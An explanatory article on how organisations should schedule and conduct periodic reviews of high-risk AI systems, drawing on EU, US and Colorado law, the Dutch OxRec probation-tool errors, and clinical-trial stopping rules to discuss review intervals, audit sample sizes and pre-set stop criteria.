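# Scheduled review of high-risk AI systems: what the record must contain and how a review can stop a system

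## What a scheduled review is and why it does not wait for an incident

A scheduled review of an AI system in use falls due on a set date, whether or not an incident has occurred. A lift is likewise inspected on schedule, even if it has never broken down. Reviewers look at what the system has done since the last review, and someone with the authority to do so then decides whether the organisation will keep using it, restrict it or stop using it. These reviews matter most for high-risk systems, meaning AI systems whose failure could seriously affect people's safety, rights or livelihood.

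In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency uses a model to screen 10,000 claims a month. The model passes most claims on for payment and holds the rest for a caseworker to check. Some of those holds are mistakes that delay payment to people who are entitled to it. At launch, the model wrongly held 2% of the claims it screened, or 200 a month. The agency has set a limit of 3%, or 300 a month.

### Monitoring, incident review, audit and approval

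The agency probably already measures its wrongly-held rate every week or month. This is ongoing monitoring, the continuous or frequent measurement of a system in use. It supplies evidence for reviews but does not determine whether the system stays in use. The rate can rise above 3% on a dashboard and stay there for half a year if nobody is responsible for acting on it.

An incident review starts from a particular harm, failure or complaint and works backwards to the cause. It can't wait for a scheduled date, and a scheduled review doesn't replace it. But an incident review needs a trigger, and the official thresholds can be high. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of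 the laws that protect fundamental rights. One benefit payment that arrives three weeks late doesn't obviously meet this definition. Three hundred late payments a month might, as a breach of fundamental rights law, but someone has to count them to discover the pattern.

In an external audit, an outside body checks the system against a standard or examines a particular question about it. The auditor reports its findings, and the organisation normally decides whether to keep using the system. An audit can overlap with a scheduled review, since outsiders may carry out the review or the reviewers may use an audit as evidence. A scheduled review is defined by its set date and the decision that must follow it.

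Approval before launch is the closest in form to a scheduled review, since it also ends in a decision. But its evidence is weaker because only test results and forecasts are available before launch. Twelve months later, reviewers can examine 120,000 screened claims and what caseworkers found when they opened the held ones.

US federal policy treats these as separate jobs. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum that binds federal agencies, requires tests before deployment and ongoing monitoring afterwards. It also requires an impact assessment that includes a schedule for periodic reassessment, comments from an agency reviewer who took no part in development, and the signature of the official who accepts the risk. The EU text is looser on timing. *Recital 65* of the AI Act calls for providers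 to review and update their risk management "regularly" but sets no interval.

### What incidents leave hidden

Scheduled reviews are needed because some failures never produce an event that would prompt a response. Good monitoring and a quick response may be enough for sudden, visible failures.

Slow loss of accuracy is the most obvious of them. Suppose the agency's wrongly-held rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point a month, perhaps because claimants' working patterns no longer match the data that trained the model. Each month brings ten more mistakes than the month before. After ten months the rate has reached the 3% limit, and the model has wrongly held 550 more claims than it would have at the launch rate. No single month looks like an incident. Monitoring would catch this drift if the agency measured the right number and somebody looked at it, so drift alone is a fairly weak argument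 for a separate review.

The case for scheduled review is stronger when the people harmed don't know what harmed them. A claimant whose benefit payment is delayed by an AI system knows only that it is late. Benefit offices have always been slow, so the claimant phones, waits and eventually gets paid, and the office logs the call as a query about timing. The Office of Management and Budget counts risks from AI whether or not the people affected are aware of its influence, and even when it isn't apparent that a decision took place, as when a system "silently declines to take an action". Complaints are a poor way to detect such harm, so reviewers have to examine a sample of cases nobody complained about.

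Complaints also rarely mention a change in how a system is used or whom it is used on. The agency might extend the model from housing support to disability support because the forms look similar, or a change in the law might bring in thousands of self-employed claimants unlike anyone in the training data. The software is the same, but the old test results are from a different job than the one it now does. This is why the federal memorandum's definition of a "significant modification" includes changes to the context, scope or purpose of use as well as changes to the system itself.

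A system's purpose can also lapse. Suppose the agency bought its model to clear a backlog, and the backlog is gone. The model still performs as it did, at 2%, well within the limit, so there is no malfunction to report and monitoring will show no problem. But it still holds up 200 rightful claims a month, and the agency no longer gets the benefit it bought the model for. Someone has to ask again why the agency uses the model, and in practice people ask that when a scheduled date requires them to.

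In 2025 the Dutch justice inspectorate examined the software for OxRec, a risk assessment tool used by probation officers, and found two errors that had been there since the tool went into use in 2018. OxRec, which comes from Oxford University, uses thirteen facts about a person, such as age, sex and drug misuse, to estimate the chance of reoffending within two years. Dutch probation officers use it when they advise prosecutors and judges, in some 44,000 cases a year according to DutchNews.nl (2026). Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) reports that the formulas for prisoners and for people outside prison were swapped, and that the software gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of the 0.571 in the published model.

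The inspectorate then ran simulations over the possible combinations of inputs. The errors, together with flaws in how the probation service applied the model, put about 21% of cases in the wrong risk category for general reoffending, with two thirds of those rated too low. About 6% of cases were in the wrong category for violent reoffending.

No single case could have exposed the errors. A wrong percentage looks just like a right one, and when someone with a low score reoffends, that doesn't prove the score was wrong, because some people with correct low scores will reoffend. A chart of average scores wouldn't have helped much either, because the errors were there from the first day, so there was no correct period to compare with.

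The case is limited evidence for scheduled reviews. The inspection was a one-off, and a decent check of the code before launch would also have found the swap. The tool was also used openly, since every advice report stated that the officer had used OxRec and gave the score. The case does support the narrower claim that years of uneventful use are weak evidence that a system works. The inspectorate found no clear policy for periodically validating or evaluating the tools, and recommended one.

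Another problem was that OxRec's weights come from data on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, while the probation service applied it to Dutch suspects and to convicted people who had never been in prison. One standard measure of such a tool is how reliably it ranks people who reoffend above people who don't, where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. OxRec scored 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in a Dutch validation study. Seena Fazel, one of its developers, told NL Times (2026) that it is wrong to describe the algorithm as relying on older Swedish data. The inspectorate's account is partly consistent with both views. The developers recalibrated the model in 2018, which lowered everybody's score in the same way and gave the general level of the scores a Dutch basis, but they kept the Swedish weights, so the comparison between one person and another still rested on Swedish data.

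The probation service paused OxRec on 12 February 2026. In its letter to parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid acknowledges that nobody can now establish whether the wrong scores changed officers' advice, because a human judgment can't be reconstructed after the fact. If a review had taken place earlier, fewer of these judgments would have been in question.

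### Provider and deployer

Fazel also told NL Times that the faulty predictions came from how the local system implemented the software, and that the original developers had no part in the implementation. If so, the errors arose as the model passed from its developers to its users.

The EU AI Act calls these two roles provider and deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. In the running example, the agency is the deployer and the company that sold it the model is the provider. If the agency had built the model itself and put it into service under its own name, it would be both.

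The provider knows how it trained the model and may hear about similar problems from other customers, while the deployer knows who is claiming this year, what the caseworkers found, and whether anyone still needs the system. The Act's term "post-market monitoring" refers only to the provider's work of collecting and reviewing experience from the use of systems it has sold. A provider can do this conscientiously and never learn that one customer has connected two formulas the wrong way round.

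### What counts as high-risk

The definition at the start of this section is a working one, and the law draws the line differently from place to place.

The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two ways for a system to be high-risk under the EU AI Act. One is to be a product, or a safety component of a product, that product law already requires a third party to check before sale. An amendment of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), narrows this criterion. According to its recitals, a system fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, which excludes AI that serves only convenience or efficiency.

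The other way a system can qualify as high-risk is through a list of uses, *Annex III*, which ranges from biometrics and exam grading to asylum claims and the courts. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but the exemption does not apply if the system profiles people.

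The benefits agency probably could not use the exit, even though a caseworker makes the final decision on every held claim. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives the example of a tool that flags benefit applications for a human to investigate. The Commission classes it as high-risk because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. These classifications could still change a little, since the Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* page refers to the guidelines as a draft. The rules for systems on the list apply from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

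The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum for US federal agencies defines AI as "high-impact" when its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, even if a human oversees the system. The memorandum presumes that AI used to decide eligibility for benefits or to detect fraud is high-impact, though an official can explain in writing why a particular use falls outside the definition. For the agency's model, the official might argue that caseworkers, who look at each held claim afresh, are the real basis for the decision. That may be true of the final decision, but claims are held on the model's output alone, and people have to wait because of the hold.

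Both regimes also have to settle whether a system is AI. The Dutch probation organisations thought OxRec wasn't, since it doesn't keep learning from new cases, so they had not prepared for the AI Act. The inspectorate disagreed and classed it as high-risk. In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues use OxRec to explore where classical statistics ends and AI begins. The answer matters a great deal for legal duties but much less for deciding whether to hold a review, because a swapped formula does the same harm whether or not the tool counts as AI.

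The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, organise their safety policies around catastrophic risk. The wording varies, but the term broadly means harm on the scale of mass deaths or enormous economic damage, for example because a model helps someone make a biological weapon or because people lose control of it. The nearest term in the EU AI Act is "systemic risk", which is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and can spread "at scale across the value chain". A benefits model will never come near that threshold, even if it delays a great many claims. The agency also has a narrower task, because it reviews one system in one use, while an AI company reviews what a model could do whoever uses it.

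In either setting, a review can take place on time and uncover a problem, yet change nothing. Suppose the agency's reviewers discover that the wrongly-held rate has passed 3%. They might write a memo that nobody has to sign, recommend closer attention and move on, and the model would screen another 10,000 claims the next month. Whether that happens depends largely on what the agency has decided beforehand about what reviewers must record and how a review can stop the model.

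## How often to review, and what to cover

The agency first has to choose an interval between reviews. Longer intervals take less work, but a fault can run for longer before anyone finds it. The agency can roughly estimate the harm from this delay with simple arithmetic.

### What an interval costs

Suppose a fault raises the wrongly-held rate from 2% to 3%, and nobody acts on the dashboard, so only the review finds it. The model now wrongly holds 100 more claims a month. If the fault is equally likely to start on any day between two reviews, it will on average have run for half the interval when the reviewers find it. If T is the interval and D is the time the agency then takes to decide what to do and do it, the mean delay from the start of the fault to its correction is T/2 + D, and the longest is T + D.

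If D is one month, yearly review gives a mean delay of seven months, or 700 extra people, and a worst case of 1,300 extra people. Quarterly review reduces the mean to 250 and the worst case to 400.

| Interval | Reviews a year | Extra people affected per fault, on average | Extra people affected per fault, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | one every three years | 1,900 | 3,700 |
| One year | 1 | 700 | 1,300 |
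| Six months | 2 | 400 | 700 |
| Three months | 4 | 250 | 400 |
| One month | 12 | 150 | 200 |

The gains from more frequent reviews shrink quickly. Going from one review a year to two spares an average of 300 people per fault, going from two to four spares another 150, and going from four to twelve spares another 100. With monthly reviews, most of the remaining delay is the month the agency takes to act. A fault affects more people on average when an agency reviews every quarter but takes three months to act (450 people) than when it reviews every six months and acts within a month (400).

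Each review also requires staff to re-examine a sample of claims and question the provider and the caseworkers, and a senior official to make a decision. The agency can measure this work in the same units as the harm by asking how many wrongful holds, C, a review would have to prevent to be worth doing. If a fault affects H extra people each month it lasts, and a fault starts once every Y months, then reviewing every T months takes work equivalent to C/T wrongful holds a month, while undetected faults affect (H/Y) × (T/2 + D) people a month. The total is lowest when T = √(2CY/H).

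If the agency sets C at 100 people and expects one such fault every two years, the best interval is √(2 × 100 × 24 / 100), or about seven months. This is a rough guide, because nobody knows Y precisely for a new model. But because the formula takes a square root, a guess at Y that is wrong by a factor of four changes the interval by only a factor of two. For the same reason, an agency that screens four times as many claims should review about twice as often, other things being equal.

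These figures assume that every review finds the fault. If each review has only a 50% chance of finding it, the mean delay rises to 1.5T + D, or 1,900 people with yearly review and 550 with quarterly review. Four hasty reviews a year could therefore do better than one thorough review, for which the figure is 700. But this holds only if each review has an independent chance of finding the fault, and often it doesn't. Reviewers who looked only at average scores would have missed the swapped formulas in OxRec, the Dutch probation tool, every quarter from 2018 onwards.

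### Calendar, risk, volume or change

A fixed calendar is the simplest way to set the date. Anyone can see when a review is due and whether it is late, and the people who run the system don't have to agree that it needs one. Annual review of research on human subjects follows a fixed calendar. But a harmless system then gets as much attention as a dangerous one, so some schemes shorten the interval where a failure would do more damage, as with the six- and twelve-month examinations of lifting equipment in Britain. Frontier AI companies, whose models change fast, have moved towards risk reports every three to six months.

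US bank regulators no longer set a fixed interval for reviewing the statistical models that banks use for decisions such as whom to lend to. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance that asked banks to review their models at least once a year. On 17 April 2026, the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance. Under the Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, how often a bank validates a model, meaning checks that it performs as expected, varies with the model's purpose and method, how much it changes, the limits of the data and "other practical constraints".

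The 2011 document was also guidance, not a regulation. But *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a comparison by the consultancy Patomak, calls annual review both an "expectation" and a "requirement", and many banks probably experienced it as both. The 2026 text is explicit that regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices caused by poor management of models. The OCC had already clarified in 2025 that its guidance did not require community banks to validate models every year, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that announced the change.

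There is a decent case for the change. A yearly review of a stable model that affects very little takes time that experts could spend checking one that changed last month. The new guidance bases the amount of effort on a model's "materiality", which combines how much of the bank's business depends on the model's output with what the bank uses the model for. The square-root rule also supports the change, since it gives different review intervals to systems that do different amounts of harm.

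Because the bank ranks its own models, it can wrongly rank one as minor and give it a long review interval, which makes the mistake harder to discover. A fixed maximum time between reviews limits the damage from such errors. Patomak suggests that banks may want to keep annual review for their most material models, including those with assumptions about markets that can shift. The OCC's bulletin cites supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling as reasons for the revision, but it gives no figures on what fifteen years of annual reviews caught or missed, so it is weak evidence that yearly review was a waste of effort.

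The 2026 guidance also leaves out generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, because the regulators consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". That is a reason to be cautious about writing detailed rules, but also to review such systems more often. For now, each bank must work out its own controls for them, and the regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use AI.

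Reviews can also be scheduled by number of decisions. A faulty screening model does more harm the more claims it screens, and a fixed calendar doesn't adjust for that. If the agency reviews after every 30,000 claims, it will do so quarterly at today's volume and every six weeks if volume doubles. A count also helps when there are few decisions. A model that screens 100 claims a month would wrongly hold about six people in a quarter at a 2% rate and nine at 3%. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, so reviewers need more cases before they can learn much from the rate. But a little-used system could go years without review if the schedule depended only on a count, so the count should only be used to move a review date earlier.

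The arithmetic above also assumed that faults start at random, but many arrive with a new version, a new data source or a new group of claimants. If the agency reviews one month after such a change and takes another month to act, a fault that came with the change affects 200 extra people, compared with an average of 700 under yearly review. California's privacy rules require businesses to review their risk assessments at least every three years and to update them within 45 days of a material change, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). A change is material if it creates new negative impacts, makes known ones larger or more likely, or weakens the safeguards.

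That definition is useful because it covers effects as well as software. But the 45-day deadline helps only if someone notices the change. For slow changes that nobody notices, the business is left with the three-year limit, which in the agency's case would mean 1,900 extra people on average. The California rule also requires the business only to keep its assessment accurate, not to decide whether to keep using the system.

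A reasonable schedule for the agency would be a review every quarter, or sooner if the model has screened 30,000 claims, plus a review within a month of any material change. Once a year, the reviewers would also check the code and formulas against the provider's documentation. This check is slow, but it would have caught the OxRec errors.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act sets no fixed interval for reviews. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, with "regular systematic review and updating". The provider must identify foreseeable risks, estimate them, take measures against them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also look for other risks in the data from post-market monitoring. Article 72 requires providers to do this monitoring and, as Agent Liability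 EU's *EU AI Act · Article 72* explains, to respond to what they find. The monitoring is based on a plan that forms part of the system's technical documentation.

A provider could meet both articles with a monthly review or, arguably, a yearly one. Both duties fall on the provider, so neither sets a date on which the benefits agency must decide whether to keep the model.

The European Union's amendment of July 2026 then postponed much of this. Article 9 now applies from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as the agency's model. It applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need third-party checks. Lawmakers delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were running late. The Commission had first proposed to start the duties once it confirmed that the standards were available, or on a final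 deadline if that came first. Parliament and the member states' governments preferred fixed dates, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

The amendment also changed Article 72, but only its third paragraph. The Commission will now publish guidance with a voluntary template for the monitoring plan, due by 2 September 2027, instead of imposing a binding template. Lawmakers wanted to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisations. The voluntary template can recommend a standard review interval but can't require one, as a binding template could have.

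The start date for Article 72 is less clear, because the new dates cover three sections of Chapter III and Article 72 is in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology laws, lists the monitoring duty as applicable since 2 August 2026 for AI in regulated products. That matches the wording of the timetable, but the duty probably has little effect yet. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, so it is unclear which systems the duty could apply to. The amended Article 111 also exempts systems that were on the market before the Chapter III dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

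That exemption applies to the agency's model, which is already in use. Before 2 August 2030, only a significant design change would bring the provider and the agency under the high-risk rules. Extending the same software to disability claims would probably not count, because the design would stay the same. The provider and the agency must comply by that date in any case, because a public authority uses the model.

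Colorado came close to requiring a yearly review. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) called on deployers to review each high-risk system every year to ensure that it was not causing algorithmic discrimination. Workforce Bulletin reported that deployers could do this themselves or hire someone else to do it. HR Dive also described a duty to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of any modification.

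The legislature repealed the act, including that duty, before it took effect and replaced it with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). The annual review had been one of the steps that entitled a deployer to a presumption of reasonable care. The new law drops both the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It requires developers to notify deployers of material updates, and deployers to keep records for three years. A person who receives an adverse decision can ask for a human to reconsider it, as far as that is commercially reasonable. This may well help the person who asks, but as a way to find hidden faults it has the same weakness as complaints.

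Colorado's replacement statute applies from 1 January 2027. In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI might delay it. The date had not changed by 20 November, when Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compared the Colorado and California rules in *A view from DC*. The detailed Colorado rules were less settled. In late October, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, was still asking for a grace period of at least twelve months after the final rules are published.

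### The whole system in its present use

A review held on time can still cover too little if reviewers test only the model, which they may be tempted to do because it comes with test results. A claimant's wait also depends on the score the agency sets for holding a claim, the records it draws from other departments, and the caseworkers who open the held claims.

The caseworkers also affect the recorded error rate, because the agency only learns that a hold was wrong when one of them clears it. Suppose staff cuts halve the time they have for each claim, and they start upholding holds they would once have cleared. If they miss 50 of the 200 wrongful holds in a month, the recorded rate drops from 2% to 1.5%. The dashboard shows an improvement while 50 people lose money they are entitled to. To catch this, the reviewers need a second person to re-examine a sample of the holds that caseworkers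 upheld. They should also check how long claims wait in the queue, since a wrongful hold that lasts two days does much less harm than one that lasts three weeks.

Colorado's new law defines "meaningful human review" in a way that also gives agencies elsewhere a useful checklist. The person reviewing a decision must have the authority to override it and training for the job, must consider the primary evidence, and must not "default to the system output". They also need enough information to understand the system's limits and the main factors behind its output. Whoever conducts the scheduled review could test most of this in an afternoon by sitting with a few caseworkers.

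Components from vendors are harder to examine. The 2026 bank guidance applies the same principles to purchased models as to those built in-house, while accepting that a vendor may not share its code, data or method. A bank should still learn what it can about the model's design and development data, and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. The agency can do a similar check without seeing any code by keeping a few thousand old claims with known correct answers and running them through the model at every review. If the results differ from last time and the provider has announced no update, the reviewers know to ask what changed.

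Such a test is useful even where the law requires notice of updates. Colorado defines a material update fairly broadly, covering patches, model parameters and default settings that are likely to affect performance. But bug fixes that make no material difference are exempt, and the developer decides whether a fix is exempt before it knows how the fix will perform on a particular agency's claims.

Small changes also add up. If five updates each raise the wrongly-held rate by 0.2 percentage points, the rate goes from 2% to 3%, though no single increase looks serious. Reviewers who compare each version only with the previous one may approve all five. They should compare the present system with the version the agency last reviewed and decided to keep, and occasionally with the version it approved at launch.

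Changes of use need the same treatment. Under the bank guidance, even a sound model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it, and a bank extending a model to a new use should consider further analysis. The provider's review under Article 9 of the EU AI Act is no substitute, because it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. It would not cover the risks from an understaffed office with a six-week queue, for example.

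Finally, the agency may have other models that draw on the same data. If its fraud checks and its claims screening both use one feed of income records, an error in the feed will cause a small problem in each, and two separate reviews might pass both. The bank guidance calls for attention to this kind of aggregate risk. To apply it, the agency would list the shared data sources at each review and find out what else depends on them.

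## Deciding in advance which findings will stop the system

Suppose the agency's reviewers audit a sample of claims and find a wrongly-held rate of 3.2%. The limit is 3%, so the model should stop. But somebody will point out that a faulty data feed caused most of the errors in March, that the sample was small, and that without the model caseworkers would have to check 10,000 claims a month by hand. All of this may be true, but nobody would have mentioned it if the rate had been 2.8%.

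Reviewers need stop criteria before they have data. A stop criterion is a finding, written down before the review, that requires use of the system to end or pause. Once people know a result, even honest people who built, bought or defended the system will find reasons to treat it as an exception. Clinical researchers have worked on this problem for about sixty years, and most of their methods also apply to reviews of AI systems.

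### Charters, closed sessions and boundaries

A large drug trial can run for years, and someone has to check the results along the way in case the drug is doing harm. In 1967 an advisory group told the US National Heart Institute to give this job to a committee that included outside experts, because the people who design and run a trial may not judge its early results objectively. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recounts this history in *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006). The FDA generally recommends a committee for any controlled trial that compares rates of death or serious illness, but its regulations require one only for emergency research without the patients' consent.

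The committee works under a charter. FDA's draft revision of its advice, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), recommends that the charter list the questions the committee will answer, the recommendations it can make, its meeting dates and the data it will see. Every member should agree to the charter before the first analysis, and ideally before the first patient joins. *Recommendations for data monitoring committees from the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative* (Calis, Archdeacon and colleagues, 2017) adds that the committee should approve the empty tables and charts for its reports before it sees any data. The benefits agency could do the same at no cost. If the blank table already has a row for self-employed claimants, the agency would find it awkward to drop that row because its number looks bad.

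The committee then examines the results at planned interim analyses, often every six months. It discusses them in a closed session attended only by its members and the statistician who prepared the figures. The company that pays for the trial can attend an open session on matters such as recruitment, but it doesn't learn how patients on the drug compare with patients on the placebo. This secrecy mainly protects the experiment, since doctors who knew that the drug was outperforming the placebo might treat or recruit patients differently. The agency has no experiment to protect, but it would still benefit from a closed session, because reviewers can talk more freely about stopping a model when the manager who bought it isn't there.

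For each important outcome, the trial's statisticians also set a stopping boundary, the strength of evidence at which the committee will consider stopping. They usually express it as a z-score, which is the observed difference divided by the typical size of a difference due to chance. If the drug has no effect, a single analysis will give a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction about one time in twenty.

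FDA intends its 2024 draft to replace the 2006 guidance but has not finalized it. Advarra, a company that supports data monitoring committees, confirmed on 31 July in *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* (2026) that the draft was not in effect. FDA's list of *newly added guidance documents*, with entries up to 20 October 2026, has no final version either. The delay hardly matters to an agency that only wants to borrow the method, because FDA guidance is advisory whether draft or final, and both versions recommend a charter.

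Monitoring plans may soon become normal outside trials too. On 2 November 2026 the US National Institutes of Health proposed that all clinical research it supports have an approved plan for monitoring data and safety before work with participants begins, according to CITI Program's *Draft Update to Data and Safety Monitoring Policy*. Almost two thirds of that research consists of studies other than trials. Comments are due by 6 January 2027.

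### The hormone trial that stopped in 2002

The Women's Health Initiative, a US government research programme, ran one of the best-known trials to stop at a boundary. Observational studies had suggested that taking hormones after menopause cut the risk of heart disease by 40% to 50%. To test this, the investigators randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to a daily tablet of oestrogen and progestin (8,506) or a placebo (8,102). The women joined between 1993 and 1998, and the investigators planned to follow them for an average of 8.5 years.

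*Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007) describes the unusual way the trial's monitoring board set its criteria. Statisticians invented sets of results, some better than hoped and some worse, for when about two thirds of the data would be in. For each set, board members said they would stop the trial, would continue it, or couldn't decide. Their answers depended heavily on the results for heart disease and breast cancer, and the statisticians wrote the boundaries to match. An agency could do the same with half a dozen invented review results. It might learn, before the real figures arrive, that one of its senior officials would not stop the model for any of the invented results.

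The board planned to discuss stopping the trial for harm only if one disease crossed its own boundary and a "global index" suggested overall harm. For each woman, this index recorded the first of eight events: heart disease, breast cancer, stroke, a blood clot in the lung, endometrial cancer, colorectal cancer, a hip fracture, or death from another cause. The board also set a looser standard for harm than for benefit, accepting a 10% risk of a false finding instead of 5%, because the volunteers were healthy and were owed protection.

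The board met for its tenth interim analysis on 31 May 2002. Negative scores indicated harm. The z-score for breast cancer was −3.19, beyond the boundary of −2.32, and the global index was −1.62, below the −1.0 threshold the plan required. The board unanimously recommended stopping the trial. According to a government summary, *Women's Health Initiative (WHI)*, the trial ended on 8 July, after an average of 5.2 years.

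*Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (2002) reports these effects from the trial. The hazard ratio is the rate of an event in the hormone group divided by the rate in the placebo group.

| Outcome | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Difference per 10,000 women a year |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 1.29 (1.02–1.63) | 7 more |
| Invasive breast cancer | 1.26 (1.00–1.59) | 8 more |
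| Stroke | 1.41 (1.07–1.85) | 8 more |
| Blood clot in the lung | 2.13 (1.39–3.25) | 8 more |
| Colorectal cancer | 0.63 (0.43–0.92) | 6 fewer |
| Hip fracture | 0.66 (0.45–0.98) | 5 fewer |
| Global index | 1.15 (1.03–1.28) | 19 more |
| Death from any cause | 0.98 (0.82–1.18) | no clear difference |

Detecting eight extra breast cancers among 10,000 patients in a year took a comparison group, regular counting and a rule for interpreting the counts, because no doctor could have noticed the increase unaided.

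The evidence on breast cancer was less clear-cut than the crossed boundary suggests. After the writing group adjusted for the repeated analyses, the interval ran from 0.83 to 1.92, which includes no effect. The monitoring statistic was much stronger because the plan gave later cancers more weight than early ones, on the assumption that hormones take years to affect cancer rates. Most of the extra cancers did appear after the fourth year. If the board had chosen that weighting after seeing the data, critics could fairly have accused it of choosing the test to fit the result. The board formally approved the plan in early 1998, after one interim analysis, but the plan had already been nearly final for a year.

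### How many claims to audit

The criterion "stop above 3%" is incomplete until the agency also decides how many claims the reviewers will audit. Caseworkers miss some wrongful holds, so the audit uses a random sample of claims in which a second person has checked the holds.

Two kinds of mistake determine the size of the sample. The reviewers may raise a false alarm, concluding that the rate has risen when it hasn't. A one-sided 5% test keeps the chance of this at 5%. They may also miss a real rise. A test with 80% power catches the rise 80% of the time and misses it 20% of the time. If p₀ is the rate that the reviewers assume until the data persuade them otherwise, and p₁ is the rate they want to be able to tell apart from it, the sample they need is approximately

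n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

To detect a rise from 2% to 3%, the reviewers set p₀ at 2% and p₁ at 3%, which requires a sample of about 1,400 claims. To show that a model with a true rate of 2% is below the 3% limit, they swap the two rates and need about 1,590. The second sample is larger because counts vary more by chance at 3% than at 2%, and the stricter requirement now applies to the 3% rate. Halving the gap between the two rates roughly quadruples the required sample.

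To audit 1,590 claims for wrongful holds, the second checker only has to open the ones the model held, because a claim the model passed can't be a wrongful hold. If the model holds one claim in ten, that is about 160 files.

### Who has to prove what

Suppose one audit finds four errors in 200 claims and another finds 32 in 1,600. Both give an error rate of 2%, but four errors in 200 could easily come from a model whose true rate is much higher. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a one-sided 95% upper limit, the highest true rate still reasonably compatible with the result. If the true rate were above that limit, an audit of the same size would find this few errors less than 5% of the time. The upper limit is about 4.5% for the audit of 200 claims and about 2.7% for the audit of 1,600.

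Whether the agency stops the model depends on which side has the burden of proof. If the criterion is "stop if shown worse than 3%", the agency keeps the model after both audits, because neither shows that the rate is above 3%. If the criterion is "continue only if shown to be below 3%", the agency keeps the model after the audit of 1,600 but stops it after the audit of 200, even though the observed rate is the same in both.

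| Claims audited | Errors that show a rate below 3% | Errors that settle nothing | Errors that show a rate above 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 or 1 | 2 to 10 | 11 or more |
| 1,600 | 36 or fewer | 37 to 59 | 60 or more |

A "stop if shown worse" rule gives anyone who wants to keep the model a reason to collect less evidence. If the model's true rate doubled to 4%, it would wrongly hold 400 people a month, yet an audit of 200 claims would find the eleven errors needed for a stop only about 18% of the time. The agency would need more than five quarterly reviews on average, well over a year, to stop the model. A manager who wanted to keep it could do so by cutting the audit budget. Under "continue only if shown acceptable", a smaller audit makes a stop more likely, so the same manager has a reason to fund an adequate one. The same question of what must be shown arose at the Davis-Besse nuclear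 plant in Ohio, where regulators agreed to delay a shutdown for inspection and workers later found a cavity in the reactor's lid.

Putting the burden of proof on those who want to continue means that the agency will sometimes stop a good model, however. A model with a true error rate of 2% has only about a 9% chance of producing no more than one error in 200 claims, so audits that small would stop a good model at about nine reviews out of ten. An audit of 1,590 claims has 80% power, which means it would still stop a good model at one review in five. To reduce this to one in twenty, the agency would have to audit about 2,610 claims, or some 260 files if the model holds one claim in ten. That seems manageable for a model that screens 30,000 claims between reviews.

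Trials tend to follow the rule "stop if shown worse", for reasons that mostly don't apply to the agency. Researchers run a trial because they don't know the answer, and if they stop at the first bad sign, future patients may never get that answer. The participants have also agreed to take part. The agency isn't running the model to find out whether it works, and benefit claimants haven't volunteered. For a high-risk system in routine use, the burden of proof should therefore normally fall on those who want to keep it running.

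The main exception is when stopping the model would be worse than letting it run. If caseworkers without the model wrongly held 5% of claims, it would make no sense to stop the model because its rate might be as high as 4.5%. The agency should measure the error rate of its fallback, the process that does the model's work during a stop, before it sets a limit.

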